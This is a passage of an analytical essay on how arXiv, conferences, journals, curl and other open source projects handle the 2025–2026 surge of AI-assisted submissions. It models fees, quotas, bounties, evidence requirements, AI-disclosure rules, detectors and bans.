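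Very small projects don't need any of this, since a project that receives two reports a month can read both. The difficult cases are teams that can't read every submission and don't receive enough to measure quality before the mix may have changed again. They could pool their audits with similar projects, but curl and Ruby had very different experiences in 2025, so a pooled figure could be wrong for both. It is better used to decide when to run a local audit than to set the local cutoff.

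Journals have a different problem, because their full reviews are sometimes wrong too. The rule of three assumes that an audit always recognises a good submission. In the rough model of NeurIPS reviewing, a committee accepts 63% of good papers and 11% of weak ones, so if it audited 60 weak papers, it would approve six or seven by mistake. An editor therefore has to apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the audit itself. If the committee approved 12 of 60 rejected manuscripts, the estimated good share would be (20 − 11)/(63 − 11), or about 17%, instead of 20%. A grant agency has a harder problem, because it can fully test a rejected proposal only by funding it.

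The most awkward objection is that submitters respond to the filter. Suppose a strict filter has discouraged careless submitters, and the gate now receives 60 good submissions and 40 bad ones. It relaxes the filter, the careless submitters hear about it, and the number of bad submissions triples, so only a third of submissions are good. A gate with just two levels would tighten again, drive the careless submitters away, see the share of good submissions recover, and relax once more. A gate with a middle level could settle there, because the best cutoff when a third of submissions are good is close to that level's. The team should treat the first audits after any change as a test of the new rules, because its earlier measurements come from a different mix of submitters.

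Individuals can do this deliberately by building a good record and then exploiting the lighter checks it earns. Random checks limit how long this works. If a gate reads a random two in five submissions from a trusted source, as in skip-lot inspection, it will catch at least one of five bad ones about 92% of the time. But the others may already have been accepted, so accepting submissions unread is safe only where the gate can reverse the decision.

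## Fees, quotas, rewards and required evidence

A review institution can also influence what people send. It can charge for submissions, limit how many each person may send, pay for good ones, or require evidence with each. All four change what a submitter stands to gain or lose by submitting, so they can change the share of submissions that are good.

### How a cost separates good submissions from bad

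Suppose acceptance is worth *v* to a submitter, and submitting takes money or effort worth *c*. Someone who expects to succeed with probability *q* will submit if *qv* is greater than *c*. If reviewers accept 90% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones, then people with good work will submit and people with bad work won't, as long as *c* is between 0.1*v* and 0.9*v*. The effort of writing a paper or a bug report often used to fall in that range. Once AI reduces that effort below 0.1*v*, people with bad work submit too.

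A requirement can also work because good submitters can meet it more easily. For example, writing code that triggers a flaw may take ten minutes if the flaw is real, but is impossible if the submitter imagined it.

When the cost is the same for everyone, its ability to separate good papers from weak ones depends on how well reviewers can tell them apart. In the rough model of NeurIPS committees, reviewers accept about 63% of good papers and 11% of weak ones, which narrows the useful range to between 0.11*v* and 0.63*v*. If reviewers accepted both kinds equally often, there would be no useful range.

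A gate can widen the range of fees that deter bad work but not good work by refunding the fee when it accepts a submission. Submitters then pay only if they are rejected, so they will risk a fee of *φ* if *qv* is greater than (1 − *q*)*φ*, where *q* is their chance of acceptance and *v* is the value of being accepted. If good work has a 90% chance of acceptance and bad work has a 10% chance, submitters would risk up to 9*v* on good work but only 0.11*v* on bad work. Even a small deposit would deter many weak submissions at little expected cost to good submitters.

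Since May 2026, authors who send arXiv unchecked output from a language model have risked a year's suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. This standard puts careful authors at almost no risk, but it also leaves little risk for careless authors who delete the obvious traces.

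Penalties also need to be tied to an identity that is hard to replace. Stenberg found that bans hardly worried newcomers to HackerOne, who could open another account the next week. ICLR, the AI conference, ties submissions to a more lasting identity by publishing authors' names after anonymous review, even on rejected papers.

Submission fees work poorly when good submitters gain little from acceptance. Someone who finds a flaw by chance and reports it as a favour may give up when asked to pay, while someone hoping for a reward pays. A $100 fee is trivial for an author whose university covers it but prohibitive for many others. Newcomers may also stay away because they don't know how good their work is.

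People also act on the chance of success they expect, which may be far from the real one. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey of authors at a major computer science conference. The median author gave their own paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 25%. A fee of 0.4*v* should deter an author with a 25% chance, but an author who thinks the chance is 70% will pay it, so the fee can sort people by confidence.

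### Why a journal charges and curl does not

On September 1, 2026, the journal *California Management Review* began charging for submissions after a sharp rise in manuscripts. According to Lawford, it had already limited how many papers each author could send and found the limits insufficient.

People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge a fee to submit a report, and some of them would refund it for valid reports. In 2025 Stenberg called the idea rather hostile for a project that wants to be as open as possible, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. In January 2026 he added that taking payments from many countries and handling refunds and complaints would create more work. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule out that curl might have to charge one day.

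Both decisions make sense given what submitters gain. A published paper can help its author get a job or a promotion, so most authors with good work will pay if they can afford to. A vulnerability report mainly benefits curl's users. Since curl no longer pays for reports, the reporter gets little beyond a credit in the advisory, and even a small fee could outweigh that.

### Submission quotas in 2026

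A quota limits volume without charging anyone. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went well above it. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

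September's 40,363 submissions had led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate part of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

Journals and conferences have set different limits on submissions. Lawford describes the quota at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), where submissions had tripled in a year and many people were sending four to six papers within a week or two. *The Accounting Review* limits how many papers an author can submit over two years instead of one. JPART, a public administration journal, lowers its cap for authors whose papers the editors reject without review. The US National Institutes of Health announced a yearly cap on grant applications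 in July 2025.

| Institution | Limit | Whom it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month, 3 active at once | the person who submits |
| TMLR | a yearly quota, with a formula for papers with several authors | each author |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, but only 1 with no qualified reviewer among its authors | each author |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions in any 24 months | each author |
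| JPART, from 2027 | 3 a year, or 2 if editors reject both without review | each author |
| National Institutes of Health | 6 applications a year | each lead researcher |

The ICLR guidelines define a qualified reviewer as someone who has published in one of the main AI conferences or journals. When authors submit their abstracts, the conference warns those who exceed a limit. If they don't withdraw enough papers, it rejects the excess at random.

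The limit of 20 papers affects almost no authors, since fewer than 0.2% submitted more than that in 2026. The ICLR organisers found it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high because junior researchers can't always control how many papers their supervisor joins.

The limit of one paper for newcomers matters more. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author who reviewed for the conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among the authors. These figures imply that roughly one accepted paper in twelve came from this group, and the organisers say many of its papers were excellent. About 40% of the group's papers had authors with more than one paper in the group, so the new limit would have removed fewer than 8% of all submissions.

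Authors can get around these rules. A newcomer with three papers can add an established researcher who did none of the work as a co-author, and the ICLR organisers are watching for such arrangements. arXiv counts only the person who submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Lawford notes that a rule that instead charges every co-author in full may discourage collaboration.

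arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and nobody knows how many papers people would have sent without the limit. A quota restricts each author, so the total can still rise if more people submit. Dietterich's complaint was about a few authors who took up too much of the moderators' time, and the number of rejected papers per moderator would be a better test of whether the rule has helped.

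### An author with ten papers and two places

Lawford's model explains how a quota could improve submissions as well as reduce their number. An author has *M* papers and may submit *K* of them. The value of each paper is a random number between 0 and 1, and the author knows which papers are better than others. The author sends the best *K*, and their average value is typically

$$1-\frac{K+1}{2(M+1)}$$

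If AI helps authors write more papers, those they submit under a quota get better on average, even if the extra papers are no better than the old ones. For example, if a paper's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, ten papers divide that range into eleven gaps that are equal on average. The best paper therefore averages 10/11 and the second best 9/11, so an author who can submit only two sends papers averaging 0.86, compared with 0.5 for all ten. With 20 papers to choose from, the best two would average 0.93.

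The author only has to rank the papers, so overconfidence does no harm if it applies to all of them. Lawford cites a study of ICML, another leading AI conference, in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores. In 2026, ICML used such rankings to flag papers whose review scores differed sharply from the author's ranking.

If authors ranked their papers by guesswork, the two they sent would average 0.5, and the quota would only reduce volume. Real authors fall between guesswork and perfect ranking. If a paper that its author rates 0.1 higher is only 0.05 better on average, the two papers would average about 0.68.

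### When a quota beats a fee

Lawford compares the quota with a fee that produces the same total number of submissions. Under the fee, authors send every paper whose value to them exceeds what the fee costs them. If the fee affects everyone equally, authors with ten papers send those with a value above 0.8, which average 0.9. The quota's average is only 0.86. The fee does better because an author with four excellent papers can send all four, while an author without any sends nothing.

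The fee loses this advantage if it burdens some authors more than others. In the table, it burdens half of the authors less than the other half, and the average number of submissions per author is always two.

| Rule | Cutoff for the two halves | Papers sent by each half, per author | Average value of papers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, felt equally | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2 and 2 | 0.90 |
| Fee, felt somewhat unequally | 0.7 and 0.9 | 3 and 1 | 0.875 |
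| Fee, felt very unequally | 0.6 and 1.0 | 4 and 0 | 0.80 |
| Quota of two | none | 2 and 2 | 0.86 |

In the third row, authors who hardly notice the fee send their third and fourth best papers, while the others send nothing. The simplest version of Lawford's condition is that a quota does at least as well as the fee when

$$\text{CV}^2\ge\frac{K}{(M-K)(M+1)}$$

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee divided by the mean. With ten papers and a quota of two, quotas do better than fees when the CV is above about 15%. The table's second row has a CV of 12.5%, and its third has 25%. A professor with a grant and a student without one probably differ by much more than that, so this part of the model favours quotas at any gate where authors pay for themselves.

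If the strongest authors have small budgets, the fee keeps out more good work than in the table, and the quota's advantage grows. If they are the best funded, the fee does better.

The more papers authors have, the higher the fee has to be to hold submissions steady. Lawford gives an example in which half of the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the others. Once each author has twelve papers and the fee allows two submissions per author on average, the more sensitive half submit nothing. The submitted papers average 0.83, compared with 0.88 under a quota. With even more papers per author, this difference shrinks towards zero, but the more sensitive half still submit nothing.

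The model assumes that every author has the same number of papers, that a paper's value has an upper limit, and that authors have only one place to submit. Without the upper limit, even a fee-sensitive author would pay the fee for an exceptional paper. Lawford also treats the set of papers as fixed, although a quota might lead authors to combine several thin papers into a better one. That would help arXiv, which has complained about people splitting one study into several articles.

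### What a quota costs when most papers are good

Lawford compares the average value of the papers that reviewers read, which leaves out the good papers that authors never send. That loss depends on the base rate of good papers. In the next table, an author again has ten papers, may send two and always picks the best, but each paper is now either good or bad.

| Good share of all papers | Good share of papers sent | Good papers held back |
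|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 3% |
| 15% | 63% | 16% |
| 30% | 91% | 39% |
| 60% | nearly 100% | 67% |

When 5% of papers are good, the quota raises the share of good papers in the queue almost fivefold and keeps out hardly any good work. When 60% are good, the queue looks perfect, but the author holds back two thirds of the good papers. Records kept under the quota would show the improvement in the queue but not the good papers held back.

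Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's rule for a similar reason. The limit reflects the time volunteer moderators have rather than the amount of science people are doing, and rejected papers count towards it. Someone who uses AI and laboratory automation to go from question to result in days could reach the limit with sound work.

A quota affects most researchers much less than the table suggests, because they don't have ten papers waiting. arXiv's quota also renews every month, so an author with three papers can post the third a few weeks later, and only someone who writes more than 24 papers a year keeps falling further behind. A quota of the same size that renewed yearly would be far harsher.

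Submission limits may be necessary even if every submission is good. ACL Rolling Review organises reviewing for many language technology conferences. Its *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* describes its overload as a "luxury problem" caused by a very productive community. Its parent association is considering submission limits for the first time. When reviewers can't read everything, someone has to choose which papers get reviewed, and authors, who know their own work, may choose better than a hurried editor. A quota shares out reviewers' time, so its size should depend on how much time they have.

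### Why slop disappeared when curl stopped paying

Rewards encourage bad submissions as well as good ones. A report is worth sending if the reward, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost of preparing the report. By late 2024 curl had paid an average of about $1,220 for each rewarded vulnerability. At that rate, a report that takes $100 worth of effort is worth sending if it has at least about an 8% chance of success. If AI cuts the effort to $5, a chance of about 0.4% is enough, so a reward that might have attracted only serious researchers could attract almost anyone.

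curl stopped paying on January 31, 2026. In *curl security moves again* (2026), published before the end of February, Stenberg wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". He wasn't sure why, because the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and some people might not have found the new form yet. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and slop did not come back. The change of platform therefore can't explain the lasting improvement.

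Stenberg later credited better tools for most of the improvement. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he points out that HackerOne had done almost nothing new and that other projects saw the same change. Maintainers of the C library glibc, the text editor Vim and the software platform Node.js agreed. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list, which never paid for them, also improved at about that time.

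Google's experience suggests that money mattered too, because its open source programme was still paying when invalid AI submissions overwhelmed it in October 2026. But Google also defined a valid report more narrowly, and the other bounty programmes that HackerOne examined in 2025 paid without being flooded.

Removing the money should reduce the number of bad reports, while better tools should increase the number of good ones. February's drop looks like an effect of removing the money, although better tools could also have helped some people find out that their suspicions were wrong before they sent a report.

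The later figures look more like an effect of tools. By May, curl was receiving more than seven reports a week. About 15% of the year's reports were vulnerabilities and 43% were ordinary bugs, which leaves about three a week that were neither. In 2025 curl received about half as many reports a week, and most were probably neither. So curl seems to receive about as many unfounded reports as before, along with several times as many sound ones. The number of unfounded reports might have grown if curl had kept paying rewards. Those that still arrive are at least no longer elaborate inventions like those of 2025.

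Tools therefore probably explain most of the rise in good reports, and ending the bounty probably explains part of the fall in slop. Stenberg accepted that curl might lose some skilled researchers by ending the bounty. Five people had earned about 70% of the money paid by late 2024, so losing two or three of them could have hurt. But confirmed vulnerabilities rose steeply in 2026, so any loss of reports from skilled researchers was smaller than the gain from other reporters.

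A project that wants to pay again could reward only serious flaws. Over the first five and a half years of its bounty program, curl paid an average of about $177 per report received, good or bad. Only three confirmed flaws were rated HIGH, and they earned almost $5,000 each. Paying only for those would have cut the average to about $31 per report without reducing the rewards for the worst flaws. But reporters would argue harder about severity, and the curl team already finds those arguments tiring.

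A project that receives more good reports than it can handle has little reason to pay for more. It would get more for its money by paying people who fix the flaws, as Google still does through its programme for security improvements.

### Evidence that a machine can check

Requiring evidence also makes submitting more work, but a machine can check some kinds of evidence, most clearly reproducers, before any person reads the submission. AI now writes reproducers easily, so people with trivial findings supply them as readily as people with serious ones, and a reproducer is much weaker evidence of the sender's skill than it was.

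A working reproducer still rules out fabricated reports, but it may only trigger behaviour that curl's documentation warns about, which Stenberg says is a common mistake in reports. A machine can confirm that the behaviour occurs, but a person still has to decide whether it is a flaw.

Reproducers also save work even when they don't filter out bad reports. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg explains that the maintainers use the reproducer to understand the problem and then turn it into a test for the fix, so they have to write one if the reporter doesn't. He also asks for a patch, even one that gets only 80% of the way, and for the earliest affected version, which the advisory needs. As AI makes this evidence easier to produce, requiring it excludes fewer honest reporters and still saves the maintainers just as much time.

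Stenberg has a different reason for requesting a short opening paragraph written by a person. He thinks reporters who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences don't understand it well enough to report it. The request is a good check for people who take it seriously, but others can use AI to write a convincing paragraph.

The curl project's 200 or so automated test jobs filter out broken pull requests with almost no work from the maintainers. But an AI agent can run a project's tests and revise its code until they pass, so passing is no longer much evidence that the contributor understood the problem. Tests also can't show that the project needs the change.

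Even a free check does harm if it stops good submissions. Suppose an automated check stops 95% of reports of invented flaws but also 5% of reports of real ones, perhaps because those flaws need unusual hardware to reproduce. When 5% of reports describe real flaws, the check spares reviewers about 90 bad reports in every 100 and stops almost no good ones. When 60% do, it spares them 38 bad reports and stops three good ones. If stopping a good report is five times as bad as making a reviewer read a bad one, those three cancel out 15 of the 38 saved readings. The check can avoid most of that loss by returning incomplete reports with a request for the missing evidence instead of rejecting them.

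Evidence requirements can be most demanding in mathematics, where authors can write a proof in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. Referees then don't have to search for gaps, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the theorem is interesting.

Most other research has nothing so conclusive. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that such research is hard to check partly because of the form of a paper. An author turns a mental network of claims, evidence and assumptions into continuous prose, and every reviewer then has to reconstruct the network.

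Ma proposes that authors also submit a *blueprint*, a diagram-like record of each claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on. The idea comes from Lean projects, where mathematicians split a long proof into small statements that different people can work on separately. The author makes the blueprint once, and every reader benefits from it. If it took five hours to make and saved three reviewers two hours each, the reviewers alone would save more time than the author spent.

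That saving is hypothetical, because Ma has built only a prototype. AI could also produce a neat blueprint for a paper without substance, and in most fields no program can decide whether the evidence supports a claim. Blueprints would therefore do little to keep bad papers out, though they could help reviewers reject those papers faster. Ma designed them to help reviewers judge whether a paper is valid, so they would be less useful to a journal that receives mostly valid but unimportant papers.

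### Which costs to lower as submissions improve

Any barrier deters some good submitters and some bad ones. It does more good than harm when

$$\frac{\text{share of bad submissions deterred}}{\text{share of good submissions deterred}}>\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

Suppose again that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. When 5% of submissions are good, a barrier can be worthwhile even if it deters good submitters at almost four times the rate of bad ones. When 60% are good, it is worthwhile only if it deters bad submitters at at least 7.5 times the rate of good ones.

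Flat fees, waiting periods and limits on open reports are the first barriers to reduce. They deter people according to their money, patience or productivity, which may have little to do with whether their work is good. A barrier that deters good and bad submitters equally is worthwhile only while fewer than one submission in six is good. Apple's limit on open reports may have deterred good submitters more than bad ones, because it restricted the most productive researchers most.

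Tight quotas should loosen too, unless institutions need them to share out reviewers' time. High limits that affect few people, such as ICLR's cap of 20 papers, can stay, because they rarely stop good work but do prevent one person from flooding the queue.

Deposits refunded at the gate and penalties for fabricated references remain useful for longer because they place little burden on good submitters. They still need occasional checks, since a deposit that is small for a company may be large for a student.

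Projects should generally keep requiring reproducers, patches and automated tests, whatever share of submissions is good. Maintainers need them to fix the flaw or merge the change, even when they are sure the submission is good. The exception is a simple bug that a person reports in two sentences. If the maintainer can see the problem from the description, asking for a full reproducer first may only lose the report.

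## Trusting submitters and judging by AI use

Fees, quotas and evidence requirements influence what people send. Hurried reviewers may also judge a submission by who sent it and whether AI seems to have written it. Both shortcuts can save a lot of time, but their accuracy depends on how submitters behave, and both that behavior and the quality of submissions changed between 2025 and 2026.

### When AI use stops being a clue

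A *cue* is any feature that a reviewer can notice before reading properly, such as a new account or prose that sounds like a chatbot. Its likelihood ratio is the share of good submissions that have it divided by the share of bad submissions that have it. A cue with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that a submission is good, so it is useless however easy it is to spot.

In 2025 Stenberg began requiring everyone who reported a flaw in curl through HackerOne to say whether they had used AI. OSnews quotes him saying that the project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help, so the answer was very informative at that point. By November 2026, he wrote that hundreds of reports had arrived over the previous few months and that all of them involved AI to some extent. The table uses invented round numbers to show how informative the answer is between these two points.

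| Situation | Good share of submissions | AI use among good ones | AI use among bad ones | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an AI-assisted one is good | Chance that an unassisted one is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few good submitters use AI | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Most submitters use AI | 30% | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 24% | 46% |
| Everyone uses AI | 60% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% | – |

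In the last row, a reviewer who knew that 60% of submissions were good but still used the old ratio of 0.1 would give every report a 13% chance of being good. That is below the one-in-six break-even point from the earlier examples, so the reviewer would reject everything. In the middle row, the cue is still somewhat informative because unassisted submissions are better on average, but the AI-assisted ones are already worth reading.

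Editors' decisions at *Organization Science* give a rough ratio for manuscripts. Since ChatGPT's release, about 3% of the manuscripts that editors invited authors to revise had abstracts with an AI score above 70%, compared with about 11% of the rest. The ratio was therefore about 0.3, which made heavy AI use a fairly strong warning. For scores of 15 to 30% the ratio was about 1.3, so light use was not a warning. But the editors had read the prose before deciding, and if they disliked writing that sounded like AI, the ratio partly measures their taste.

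Reviewers can also count the same evidence several times. A report may be very long, repeat itself and use phrases common in chatbot output, all because AI wrote it. A reviewer who divides the odds by 10 for each of these features will divide them by 1,000 in total, when the evidence justifies dividing them by only 10.

A different mistake is to confuse work that uses AI with work that looks as if it does. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who edits a journal, wrote that of about a dozen papers he had suspected of being AI-written, only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Daniel Greco, another philosopher, had never read a good paper that looked to him like AI. Their experience is decent evidence about papers that look AI-written but weak evidence about papers written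 with AI's help, because a careful author who used AI and then rewrote the result would not have aroused their suspicion.

### Detectors and disclosure

Software that detects AI text is no better a guide to quality than AI use itself. If good and bad submitters use AI equally often, even a perfect detector won't help a review institution choose what to read. Detectors matter mainly to institutions that forbid or limit AI.

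Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that seven early detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of a set of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Pangram, the detector behind the *Organization Science* figures, did much better on the journal's own manuscripts, classing almost all of those from before ChatGPT as human-written. That check shows that it rarely flags human writing in one field, but doesn't measure how much AI text it misses, particularly after an author has edited it. Daily Nous advises referees not to use detectors because their accuracy is doubtful and uploading a manuscript may break confidentiality. A referee who suspects AI use should stop reading, note a few passages and write to the editor.

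The share of flagged authors who are innocent also depends on how many people break the rule. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If half of 1,000 manuscripts are AI-written, it flags 450 AI-written manuscripts and 5 human-written ones. If a ban reduces the number of AI-written manuscripts to ten, it flags nine of them and about ten human-written ones, so just over half of the flagged authors are innocent.

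Asking submitters whether they used AI is simpler, but honest answers can hurt them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that, in thirteen experiments covering tasks from analysis to art, people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. Reviewers who react the same way give submitters a reason to hide their AI use.

Open source projects have run into this problem. In July 2026, contributors to GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, argued about a policy that required contributors to disclose AI use. Moritz (2026) concluded that unless the project fully accepted AI-assisted work, the label would single out such work even when the contributor had met every other condition. One of the ready-made policies on the site *AI Contribution Policies* forbids disclosure notes and makes the submitter fully responsible for the work.

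Penalising disclosure of AI use can punish the better group of submissions. Suppose 80 of 100 submissions use AI and half of those are good, while 12 of the 20 unassisted ones are good. Careful people are more likely to be open about their methods, so suppose also that 30 of the 40 good AI-assisted submissions include a disclosure and only 10 of the 40 bad ones do. Then 75% of the submissions with a disclosure are good, compared with 37% of those without one. A reviewer who marked down the disclosed ones would soon teach careful people not to disclose.

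### Three kinds of policy

Open source projects publish their rules on AI, and in 2026 they went in quite different directions.

| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Zig, a programming language | refuses it | – |
| QEMU, which emulates computer hardware | refuses it if reviewers know or suspect AI use | – |
| Godot, a game engine | refuses substantial pieces, allows menial help such as code completion | required |
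| Rust's main repository | accepts it if a reviewer has volunteered first | required |
| Linux kernel, in general | accepts it | expected, as a tag on the patch |
| Debian, a Linux distribution | accepts it on the same terms as other work | encouraged |

Zig and QEMU are among 22 projects on Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI bans updated in November 2026. Some of the bans cover more than code. For example, stb, a set of C libraries, also refuses bug reports analysed with AI.

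Among the projects that require disclosure, Rust has the most elaborate rules. According to *Writing LLM-created code* in the Rust Compiler Development Guide, contributors who use a language model must start by describing their experience, and must find a willing reviewer before they write anything. They must write the description of the change and any comments themselves, and should leave easy issues to people who want to learn. Because a reviewer has to agree first, the number of AI-written changes can't exceed the number that reviewers are willing to read.

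The Linux kernel has a lighter rule. Under *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors should add an "Assisted-by: LLM" tag, AI agents may not sign patches, and the person who signs is responsible for all of the code. The tag doesn't have to name the model, so it would hardly help a reviewer estimate a patch's quality. When Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed simplifying the tag, Jonathan Corbet noted in the discussion that at least one maintainer was removing it from patches before applying them.

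In an August 2026 vote by Debian's developers, 273 voters ranked a proposal to allow AI-assisted work with conditions above an outright ban, and 111 ranked the ban higher (Debian, 2026). The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, explains that submitters remain answerable for quality and licensing, and that anyone planning large batches of bug reports or patches should discuss them first. She sees a weakness in relying entirely on human review, because careful reading is one of the first things teams give up when code arrives faster.

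### The case for a ban

A ban based on poor quality becomes outdated when quality improves. Other reasons for one can last much longer.

Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, argues that maintainers invest in people rather than patches. Helping a newcomer finish a first change often takes longer than writing it would, and the project benefits only if the newcomer stays and becomes trusted. If the help takes five hours more than the patch is worth, and a contributor who stays saves the project 100 hours, then helping is worthwhile when the newcomer has more than a 5% chance of staying. If 10% of ordinary newcomers stay but only 2% of those who send AI-written patches do, the project gains an average of five hours by helping an ordinary newcomer and loses an average of three by helping one who sends AI-written patches, even if the patches are equally good.

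AI use is therefore a cue about the person's future as well as the patch, and its reliability for each can change at different times. Zig also receives more good changes than its team can review, so it loses little by turning away submitters who use AI. Cro describes worthless AI patches and some authors who denied using a model until their replies showed that they had. He doesn't think all AI use is like this, but he sees no reason to bet on the riskier group.

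The ban may have kept a useful change out of Zig. According to Willison (2026), Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with its own version of Zig, made its compilation four times faster but, because of the ban, did not offer Zig the change. A Zig developer replied that the project would have refused the patch anyway because it affected the design of the language.

Godot's case also rests on training. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) describes reviewing as tedious work that volunteers find rewarding when it teaches somebody who may become a maintainer, and nobody learns from feedback that is pasted into a chatbot. Nelson, who wrote Rust's rules, makes a related point in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026). Rust's reviewers used to be reluctant to close a polished change because it showed effort and an interest in joining the project, but polish no longer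 reliably shows either. Rust had 1,281 open changes at the time, and Nelson thinks much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea.

Licensing is a separate objection to AI code. QEMU bans such code because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their work, and the project doesn't see how anyone can do so for AI output that may reproduce copyrighted material. In May, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* to relax the ban because the tools had improved and projects that accept AI code had not run into serious legal trouble. The proposal would allow AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, all of which QEMU could easily remove later. Maintainers could also make exceptions. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected that exceptions made sense if the aim was to spare reviewers work, but not if it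 was to keep tainted code out of the project. As of October 12 the ban was still in place.

QEMU's licensing argument could still hold however much quality improves, so the project isn't necessarily slow to adapt. Most projects have less durable reasons. RedMonk, an analyst firm that surveyed AI policies, found that these projects put reviewers' workload and code quality ahead of copyright.

None of these arguments works well for vulnerability reports. A maintainer who refuses an AI-written patch can write another, but a flaw exists no matter who found it. Stenberg says that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users. It would also damage the project's reputation, and some of its developers have contracts to provide customers with secure releases. A project can consistently ban AI-written code but still read AI-assisted reports and have a person write the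 fix, an option that stb's rule excludes.

Bans are also hard to enforce. Submitters who respect the rule stop using AI or go elsewhere, so the AI-written work that still arrives comes mostly from people who ignore rules or haven't read them. Its quality is a poor guide to the AI-written work the project would receive without the ban. Cro thinks critics miss the purpose of Zig's policy when they object that nobody can reliably detect AI. He has a point, because a published rule still discourages honest people and lets a maintainer close a suspicious change without a long argument.

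### How a judgement about a group can confirm itself

A reviewer who can't easily judge an individual submission may rely on the average for people like its author. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*. It can occur without any dislike of the group, and the average may be accurate. But judging people by their group's average can change that average, as Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in a 1993 model of hiring. If employers expect a group to be unqualified and seldom promote its members, those members have less reason to acquire skills, so the employers' expectation comes true.

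The same can happen to people who submit AI-assisted work. Suppose a submission is good only if its author checks the AI's output. The gate uses the quick filter from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 1.5, and its reviewers accept 90% of the good submissions they read and 10% of the bad ones. The effort of checking varies among authors, spread evenly from 35% to 110% of the value of acceptance. An author checks if the improvement in their chances is worth more than the effort.

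| Filter for this group | Chance of acceptance if checked | Chance if unchecked | Share of authors who check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, suited to a 5% good share | 40% | under 1% | about 6% |
| Light, suited to a 60% good share | 88% | 7% | about 61% |

The authors and their tools are the same in both rows, but the filter changes how many authors find checking worthwhile. Under the strict filter, checking raises an author's chances by about 39 percentage points, which is enough to persuade almost no authors to do it. Only 6% of the group's submissions are good as a result, so the strict filter looks right. Under the light filter, checking adds 81 points and most authors do it, so that filter looks right too.

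Auditing rejected submissions reveals when an ordinary filter is outdated, but it would not help here, because it would correctly find very few good submissions under the strict filter. The institution can discover the better outcome only by treating the group more leniently, telling its members, and waiting long enough for them to respond. It could limit the trial to one type of submission, since the first batches would probably still be poor.

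Rejection can also drive good submitters out of a group, as in the earlier example of discouraged submitters, and the effect is stronger when reviewers treat that group worse than others. AI users can also leave the group by hiding their AI use. Careful users, who can explain and defend their work, will find this easiest, so the group that reviewers still recognise as AI users gets worse even if AI-assisted work as a whole is improving.

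### Reputation and vouching

A submitter's record should predict quality better than the tool they used. HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each reporter and lowers it when a project closes a report as "not applicable", but not when the project closes it as "informative". Stenberg found that some reporters argued for the "informative" label, which took up still more of the team's time.

The larger difficulty, as curl found with its bans, is that anyone can open a new account, so the most a penalty can take away is the advantage an established account has over a new one. Reputation therefore restrains people who have built some up, but has almost no effect on a stranger with one bad report. A gate can fix this only by making new accounts less useful than established ones, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because dishonest submitters return under new names.

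curl's early bounty records show how much a gate could lose by listening only to people it knows. By late 2024 the programme had paid for 69 vulnerabilities, found by 27 people. Five of them had found 44. But 27 of the 69 payments, or 39%, were somebody's first, and that includes the first of the 25 that went to Harry Sintonen, the most successful reporter. A rule that admitted only people with a rewarded report would have excluded them all.

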